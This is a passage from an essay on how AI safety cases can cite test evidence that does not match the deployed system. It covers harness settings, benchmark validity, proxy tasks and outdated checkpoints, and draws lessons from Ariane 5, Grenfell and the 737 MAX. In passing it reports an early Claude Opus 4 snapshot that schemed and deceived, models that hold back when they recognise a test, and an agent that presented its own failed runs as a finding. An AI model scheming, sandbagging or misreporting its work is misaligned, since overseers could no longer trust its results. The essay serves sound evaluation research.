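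OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed about which setup was proper. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings. The official score was 7.8%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair; both points are right. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, labels each with its harness, and states in its testing policy that the two harnesses ["answer different evaluation questions"](). A safety case about what customers can do with a model through its developer's own service should presumably cite the adapter score, and a ranking of models should cite the standard one.

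ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. The model built a set of tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Differences in configuration can also inflate a model's apparent lead over its rivals. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on a well-known set of multiple-choice questions. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the rival models' scores listed for comparison came from tests without such prompting. When tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

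In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating came from real votes for an experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta mentioned in its announcement that the rating came from this variant, but LMArena's operators said it should have been clearer. When they added the version that the public could download, it ranked around 32nd.

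### Which way the error runs

A mismatch between the tested and deployed configurations weakens some claims more than others. If a system completes a task with limited tools, the test shows that it could also do so with a full set, but a failure with limited tools is very little evidence of what the system could do with a full set.

The likelihood ratio quantifies this. Suppose a model either can or cannot do a certain dangerous task when given proper tools and prompts. In a weak test setup, a capable model would fail 90% of the time because it lacks a tool, gives up early, formats its answer wrongly, or recognises the test and holds back. In a strong setup, it would fail only 5% of the time. An incapable model would fail 99% of the time in either setup and pass the other 1% through luck or marking errors.

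| | Weak setup | Strong setup |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model fails | 90% | 5% |
| Incapable model fails | 99% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure, for the claim that the model is incapable | 1.1 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a success, for the claim that the model is capable | 10 | 95 |

Someone who starts with a probability of 0.50 that the model is incapable should raise it to about 0.52 after a failure in the weak setup, and to about 0.95 after a failure in the strong one. A failure in the weak setup is therefore too little evidence to support a claim of inability. A success there can support a claim of ability, since it raises the probability that the model is capable from 0.50 to about 0.91.

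Meta's 5% was a failure in a weak setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% shows that the model can solve most of the ARC-AGI-3 games with little help. It does not show that the rest were beyond the model, and the adapter score proves that they were not.

In the engineering cases, by contrast, people drew the wrong conclusion from successful tests, because those tests were used to support claims of ability, such as that a guidance unit could survive a flight or that a panel could resist fire. The old trajectory was easier on the unit than the new one, and riveting was easier on the panel than folding. Success under easy conditions is weak evidence of success under harder ones, so a reviewer should check for easier test conditions when the safety case needs the system to succeed. When the safety case needs the system to fail, the concern is that the test was harder than actual use, because a system could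 fail the test and still succeed in use.

A single AI safety case often needs two kinds of test, because the developer may claim both that the model cannot carry out an attack and that a filter would block the attack if it tried. A test of the first claim should give the model at least as much help as it will have in use. A test of the second should use attacks at least as hard to block as those the filter will face in use. Blocking every clumsy request from a tester does not show that the filter would stop a practised attacker.

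### When evidence from another configuration counts

Requiring tests to match real use exactly would rule out almost all evidence. The Ariane board acknowledged that no ground test could expose the guidance unit to all the conditions of flight. Whoever writes a safety case can state how the test differs from real use and argue either that the difference does not affect the property in question or that it makes the test harsher.

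The board discusses one difference that does not matter. Under the original plan for the flight simulations, engineers would have disconnected the unit's sensors and fed simulated signals to the rest of it. This test could not have shown that the sensors were accurate, but it would have run the complete software and much of the electronics, so it could have supported a claim that the software would cope with Ariane 5's trajectory. The board thought that including the software and electronics was clearly worth some loss of precision, since engineers could establish the accuracy of the guidance by other means.

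It also gave the rule that a simulator should replace a real component only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered everything the simulation leaves out. The 1992 decision fails this check because the earlier tests had never included the trajectory.

A harsher test supports a claim about milder conditions, but only in the respects in which it is harsher. The supplier tested the guidance unit beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5, which was good evidence that the unit would withstand those conditions. But the tests left out horizontal speed, so they were not evidence that the unit would work at the horizontal speeds of an Ariane 5 flight.

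Arconic offered two arguments of this kind to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, and the inquiry rejected both. The first relied on British fire tests that a related panel, Reynobond 33 PE, had passed in 2006. An Arconic employee said these results gave him confidence in 55 PE, which had thicker aluminium and proportionally less polyethylene. The argument had the right form, since the panel that passed should have been the more flammable one. But nobody at Arconic could explain what had been done to apply the results to 55 PE, and the inquiry thought it unlikely that anyone had tried. The company's own witness accepted that the reports were irrelevant to 55 PE.

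The other argument was that cassettes should burn less readily than riveted panels because they have fewer exposed edges. The inquiry pointed out that fabricators cut grooves in a panel to fold it, which exposes more of the core, and that cassettes tend to trap molten polyethylene. It added that their aluminium skins are not mechanically fixed in place, so they are more likely to deform and let the flames reach the core. Arconic also already had a cassette test result that contradicted the argument, but had dismissed it as a fluke without repeating the test. A claim that a difference between configurations is harmless needs its own evidence.

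The inquiry was stricter than the Ariane board. It held that fire results for one product could not be applied to another, and pointed out that the laboratory's 1997 report on another Reynobond panel limited its results to the specimens tested. The difference makes sense because engineers can trace a number through software and work out how a faster rocket will change it, but it is much harder to predict from a drawing how a folded panel will burn.

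AI models are more like the panels in this respect. Step-by-step prompting usually improves a model's answers, but Chan notes that Google's PaLM often did worse with it. GPT-6 Astra, on the standard harness, scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A setting that made a test harsher for other models may not do so for a developer's own model, so the developer has to try it.

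With that check, the harsher test is a sensible way to support a claim that a model can't do something. The developer removes the safeguards, adds tools that the product won't have, allows many attempts and tries several levels of reasoning effort. If the model still fails, it will probably fail in the more restricted product too. The argument depends on how well the developer elicited the model's abilities, which the developer can support by showing that outside experts could not get a higher score from the same model. AI Lab Watch complains that companies mostly do not publish enough for readers to judge this. A developer who relies on tests of an earlier version, or of a model without the software it will be deployed with, needs a similar argument.

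The company with the puzzle test cannot make that argument. It tested the model without code execution, which customers will have, so the model's failures on the puzzles are weak evidence of what it can do when it can run code. The company would have to argue that running programs doesn't help in breaking into a computer network, which is implausible. It would be better to repeat the test with code execution switched on, which would remove the difference in configuration and measure how well the model solves puzzles when it can run code.

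## When does a benchmark measure something close to the claim but different?

Suppose the company repeats its puzzle test with code execution switched on. The test now uses the right configuration, but it still measures performance on puzzles. Breaking into a defended office network also requires identifying which machines are worth attacking, staying unnoticed and recovering from mistakes. A puzzle with a known answer may require none of these skills.

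Psychologists have long dealt with this problem, because nobody can measure a trait such as intelligence directly, as they can height. Psychologists instead give people a test and have to argue that it measures what its name suggests. How well it does so is called its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and examines how much evidence a benchmark score provides for claims about what its makers set out to measure.

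A safety case that cites a benchmark score needs three inferences. The first is from the score to ability on the test, which requires that the model got its score by solving the problems and not, for example, by having seen the answers. The second is from ability on the test to a wider ability, such as mathematical reasoning or skill in computer security. The third is from that wider ability to the particular ability or harm in the claim.

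GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, has some trouble with the first two. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths. But models scored significantly lower when other researchers tested them on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the original questions were in the training data. GSM8K's makers also described it as useful for probing informal reasoning, and Bean and colleagues want people to be clearer when they extend results on maths problems to logical reasoning in general.

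*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements from normative ones. The last inference often goes from a descriptive statement, that a model achieved a certain score, to a normative one, that it is safe enough to release. Drawing that conclusion from any score requires a further argument about how the score relates to the danger and how much danger is acceptable.

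### Where tests go wrong

A benchmark can be too narrow to support the claim it is cited for. Developers often test models on AIME, a maths exam that American school students sit without calculators. The examiners therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues point out that a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a similar reason for introducing a new biology benchmark in November 2026. Existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary laboratory work.

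Most tests also require abilities they aren't meant to measure. In 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the model had to give its answer in a particular format, which can itself be difficult. A model that has the relevant knowledge but gets the format wrong scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge. This is a bigger problem in a safety case arguing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than in a product comparison, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

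Finally, a test becomes uninformative when models reach its ceiling, which may be well below 100%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found a likely example in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures, where the model picks a single correct answer. On this version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version where the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

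### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to find out how often their makers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these by hand and kept the papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

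| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The makers defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| The makers gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The makers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| The makers chose all their tasks from readily available data | 12.3% |
| The benchmark used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half the papers offered no evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Even when the makers defined what they were measuring, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Benchmarks for alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often had contested definitions because their makers wanted to measure things like "harmlessness", on which people disagree.

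The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies develop for themselves and never submit to a conference, and safety cases rely heavily on those. They may be better or worse than the academic ones, but outsiders usually have less information to judge them by. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Reed and colleagues note that a reader can't tell from the description whether the questions test factual knowledge or planning.

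### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A year before that review, in *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present the resulting rise in its safety scores as evidence that it had become safer. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing", and proposed that safety researchers focus on goals they can separate empirically from general capability progress.

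Psychologists have two standard checks for this kind of problem. Tests of the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should not agree just as closely with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to language models and expresses them through a latent factor model, which treats each score as the product of hidden abilities plus some error. For a safety benchmark, a simple version might be

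$$\text{score} = a\,G + b\,S + \text{error}$$

where G is general capability, S is the safety property that interests the developer, and a and b are the weights they have in the score. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.1. If the next model gains 10 points in general capability and loses 10 points in safety, its score on the safety benchmark goes up by 7.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety, because more capable models may be safer in some respects. For example, they may make fewer mistakes when people ask them for medical advice, and a good benchmark for such mistakes would then correlate with capability too. The correlation most weakens a claim that a developer's safety work made the model safer, since the score might well have risen without that work. It matters less for a claim that the model rarely makes a certain mistake, as long as the benchmark tests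 for that mistake.

### Does a model help novices do dangerous biology?

Several AI companies have tried to show, mostly with written tests, that their models do not materially help novices make biological weapons. By 2025 the scores were too high to support that claim. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

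The tests show that the model can give expert answers to questions that experts wrote. They do not rule out that it helps novices, but they do not show that it does. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice when an answer is wrong, and still has to do the laboratory work by hand. Two studies from February 2026 measured what novices achieved, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

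| | Who does the task | What the test measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | The model alone | Answers to expert questions | Models match or beat experts on many tests |
| Computer study | Novices, with or without models | Accuracy on written and coding problems | About 5% without models, over 17% with them |
| Laboratory trial | Novices, with or without models | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% without models, 5.2% with them |

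The computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large effect. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with language models as for those with ordinary internet access (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored an average of 0.277 with models and 0.051 without.

In the laboratory, the effect nearly disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing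 the results did not know which group a participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is much too wide for a safety case to cite this result as evidence that models don't help. At its upper end, models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed, and with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result would therefore have been "no significant difference" about 64% of the time if models had doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had made no difference, at the usual significance threshold. That finding alone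 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which is weak support for the claim that models don't help.

Judging by other measures from the same trial, models probably gave a modest benefit that the main outcome did not detect. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

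Estimating real danger directly from knowledge scores would have overstated it, at least for the models of mid-2025. A group of specialists and experienced forecasters did overestimate it, predicting that 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks.

The trial could also understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, because a more practised user might get more out of a model, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because it provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project.

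In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from the stock before starting the practical work, and more of them failed at this step than the results first suggested. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the trial counted 56 as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 33 had used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those had used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

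The original count also had a construct validity problem, since it measured what people requested but readers took it to show what those people had chosen. On the corrected figures, the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%, compared with about 21% on the original count. This is an upper estimate, because the people who used the wrong materials might have failed anyway. Still, it means that the models' bad advice contributed to the poor results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

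Knowledge tests are most useful to this safety claim when the model does badly. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to get a novice through it, but answering them all doesn't show whether it can. Now that models do well on these tests, a developer who wants to make the claim needs evidence from people attempting the procedure. A laboratory trial can provide this if it is large enough, or its tasks are easy enough, for a real effect to show.

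### A coding benchmark that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model could do software engineering without help. It consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had checked the problems, and tracks progress in this kind of work as part of its safety framework.

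OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working fixes. Other tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

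Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for a better model to score higher.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the description, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

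Faulty tests lower a model's score, which would weaken a safety case's argument that a low score shows the model can't yet do much of its developer's research. Remembered answers raise the score, which would weaken an argument that a high score shows the model can reliably fix security holes. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it considered imperfect but less affected by remembered answers. *SWE-bench Verified*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, also rates the older benchmark as flawed.

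### Top of an index, below standard at work

Even a good set of benchmarks can leave out much of what a job requires. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index of capability. It has also begun testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff grade each result against the requirements they would set for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

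In that round, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In November, Epoch tested six models, including their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

Benchmarks can measure something close to the claim but different because they favour tasks that are easy to mark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did worse on open-ended work than on well-defined tasks like data analysis. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. A multiple-choice test would be unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake.

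The test is small and comes from a single employer. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks are hard for models. But the test shows that a model can lead an index built from many benchmarks and still fall short at a particular job.

An index also averages over different abilities, so two models with similar scores can have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower on software engineering. If a safety case reuses one model's tests for the other because their index scores are close, it could miss a difference in the ability that the claim is about.

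### The case for proxy tasks

A proxy task is one that testers use because the real task is too costly or dangerous. Testers can't ask novices to make a dangerous virus to see whether a model helps them, so even the laboratory trial used stand-in tasks. The Ariane board wanted a test with the guidance unit on a turntable, which would have been a proxy for a flight. Without proxies, a safety case could not cite evidence about an accident until the accident had happened.

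Cost and speed are also reasons to use proxies. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and its results appeared about six months later, by which time companies had released newer models. A developer can give every new model a written test, and weak evidence before release may be more useful than strong evidence afterwards. Proxies will therefore remain in AI safety cases, including Google DeepMind's. Some companies also survey their staff about how much a model helps, though this measures their opinion of the help.

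A proxy is easiest to defend when it is a necessary part of the real task and easier than the whole task. Choosing the right materials is one such part of the laboratory work. If a model can't help a novice choose them, even after testers have tried hard to get good answers from it, it is unlikely to help with everything else. Once a model passes the proxy test, this argument no longer works, and the developer needs a harder proxy or a different argument.

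Developers can also check whether a proxy predicts the ability they are making a claim about. The company with the puzzle test could build a practice network, let several models try to break in, and see whether those with higher puzzle scores get further. If they do, the company has the beginnings of a theory connecting puzzles to break-ins. If they don't, it has learned with a few days' work that the puzzle score is no use for this claim, before anyone has relied on it.

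When no such check is possible, the remaining option is to claim less. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers who can't show their evidence to reviewers, even in confidence, should limit their claims to what the evidence can support and not use those claims to justify a release. The same remedy applies when no one knows how well a proxy measures the ability in question. For example, a developer could accurately report that its model scored below human experts on a virology test. The safety case would then leave open whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards or find better evidence.

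## When does an analysis describe a version that has been replaced?

The company's safety case still has one mismatch, because the claim is about release 2.1 and the staff tested release 2.0. This can happen without anyone citing the wrong document. Suppose the claim had originally read "The deployed model cannot break into a defended office network without human help", and the company had supported it with a good test of release 2.0, which was the deployed model at the time. When the company deploys release 2.1, "the deployed model" refers to a different model. The claim, the test report and the arrow between them have not changed, but the report no longer describes the system that the claim is about. Naming the release in the claim helps only a little, since an author can change "2.0" to "2.1" without anyone repeating the test.

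Evidence can also go out of date while the software stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, lists changes during operation that can leave a claim without support, including changes in calibration, tools, the tasks people set and how people behave around the machine. Under its rule, nobody should presume that evidence still holds after a material change, so someone has to decide which changes are material, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX in 2016.

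### The Boeing 737 MAX

One 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. This caused a function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

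Boeing first added MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules in tight turns at high speed. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this version would activate only above a certain g-force and angle of attack, which airline flights do not normally reach. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

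Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS. The new version could act at low speed and without the g-force of a tight turn, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the earlier version. Boeing's managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft.

JATR compared the safety analyses with successive revisions of the requirements for the MCAS software.

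| Revision of the requirements | What it contained | Safety analysis on record |
|---|---|---|
| C | Values for high speed only | Yes |
| D | Values for low speed added | None found |
| E | The version that the FAA certified | None found |

Boeing did not update the analysis when it extended MCAS to low speeds because it considered high speed the critical condition. This is another argument from harsher conditions to milder ones. High speed may well have been the worse case for the original function, but the new function could also move the stabiliser much further and act in the minutes after take-off, when a crew has little height in which to recover.

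The larger movement also made safety depend more on how quickly pilots responded. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The original limit would have stopped the stabiliser after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond, but the new limit let it keep moving for about nine seconds.

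Boeing already had a result that cast doubt on the four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeated this result in successive updates of an internal document from 2015 to 2018 and never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

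Some of the assumptions were older than MCAS because Boeing had reused parts of the safety assessment for the previous model, the 737 NG. These parts included assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, which could not set off MCAS on the NG. JATR concluded that MCAS had invalidated these assumptions under certain conditions, and that nobody had formally checked them again. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, addressed the same problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When the NTSB announced its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what the two crews experienced, with several alarms and alerts at once.

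It is unclear whether an updated analysis would have prevented the crashes. Boeing had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. Engineers who analysed revision E with that assumption might have approved it too. But a new analysis would have given somebody a reason to re-examine the assumption, and JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

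### Who did not learn of the change

Boeing's managers approved the redesign at about eight in the morning. At 11:16 the same day, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the crew's operating manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. As a result, airline pilots flew the MAX with a manual that did not explain MCAS.

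The FAA board that decides how much training pilots need also had too little information to judge how an MCAS failure would affect a crew. JATR thought it reasonable to conclude that the board would not have known anything was missing. The FAA's engineers relied on certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment that did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speed.

Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about the expanded function many times, and that FAA staff had seen it operate during test flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new operating range. These accounts are compatible, because some people at the FAA could have known about the change while others were reading documents that described the earlier design.

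A reader who checked only the dates would have thought that two of the safety analyses related to MCAS were up to date. Boeing submitted a new revision of one in November 2016 and of the other in January 2017, many months after the redesign. But JATR found no documented analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. The FAA delegated final approval of both revisions to Boeing and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

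After the first crash, an FAA office drafted a review of its work on MCAS and found that Boeing had broken no rules. But the draft noted that some of Boeing's evidence was in emails and internal documents that a reader could not trace from the certification plans. The second crash interrupted the review, and the FAA never finished it.

### Tests run on earlier checkpoints

Developers keep changing an AI model in the months before its release and save copies, called checkpoints or snapshots, along the way. Tests that involve people take weeks to arrange and run, so developers often start them before the final version exists.

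OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, published in January 2025, states which results came from an earlier version of the model. Testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour and human participants in two tests of the model's persuasiveness used a near-final version. OpenAI applied these results to the released version because, it said, the two shared the same base model and differed only by small, incremental improvements in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. It ran its other tests on the released version.

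This is a better justification than most safety cases give, because it names the change. But "small" describes how much training OpenAI did, and the reader wants to know how much the behaviour changed. A shared base model is a fairly good reason to expect two versions to have the same factual knowledge, but a weaker reason to expect them to refuse the same requests, since developers teach models to refuse during post-training. OpenAI could have strengthened the argument by running some quick tests of refusal and persuasion on both checkpoints and publishing the scores.

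Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, argues that Anthropic had mitigated problems found in an early snapshot of the model. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar problems in that snapshot. It tested later versions itself but did not ask Apollo to formally assess the final one.

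OpenAI argued that too little had changed to affect a reassuring result, while Anthropic argued that enough had changed to set aside an alarming one. Both may well have been right. But any developer would like to keep relying on its good results and dismiss its bad ones as outdated, so a reviewer should ask for the same quality of evidence in either case. A claim that a developer has fixed a fault needs a test of the fixed version, preferably with the test that found the fault.

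The same question arises when one named model follows another. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or otherwise act on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Part of the argument was that the model was "sufficiently similar" to Claude Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the changes had dramatically altered the new model's alignment.

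METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rejects Opus 4.5's behaviour as a source of strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because METR judged the changes in scale and training between the two models too significant. METR had seen unpublished information about those changes and had its own measurements of the new model's abilities, which it describes as very uncertain. It asked Anthropic for empirical evidence, such as earlier experiments in which similar changes had not strongly influenced this kind of behaviour.

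Such experiments would supply the missing theory that connects the measurements of Opus 4.5 to claims about Opus 4.6. Without them, outsiders can't check either the judgement that the two models are "sufficiently similar" or METR's disagreement with it, because the details of the training are private. METR rated the problem as minor and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident without the evidence from Opus 4.6 itself, which had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

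### Models that do not exist yet

A developer may also apply a test result to models it has not yet built. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an example from the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards, and sets an alert threshold below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level.

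The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is in effect a forecast of how much models will improve before the next test. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 and the alert threshold is 60. A model that scores 59 raises no alert, and the assumption holds only if the next models gain no more than about 20 points before they are tested. A company can support this forecast with its record of past gains, but that record may not be a good guide. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, OpenAI's score with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 70.3% between July and November 2026. A forecaster in July would have needed a gap of more than 60 points to allow for that rise, although the puzzles do not measure danger.

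Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not stealthy enough, or not aware enough of its own situation, to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They object that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer is actively working to improve abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. They recommend that the safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

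The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a stricter rule for reusing an earlier assessment. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in the new model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could expect to make the model more dangerous. A model that qualifies does not need the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk.

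This rule requires the developer to test the new model, which Google DeepMind's assumption does not. How much protection the rule gives depends on the benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and o1 scored the same on the single-answer virology test, so o3 would have passed a comparison on that test, but it probably would not have passed on the harder version.

The code also requires the developer to know the reference model well, and the reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. Without such a restriction, a developer could compare each model only with the one before it. Ten successive models could each be slightly less safe than the last, and the tenth could be much less safe than the only one anybody had fully examined.

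### Tracing a change to the claims it touches

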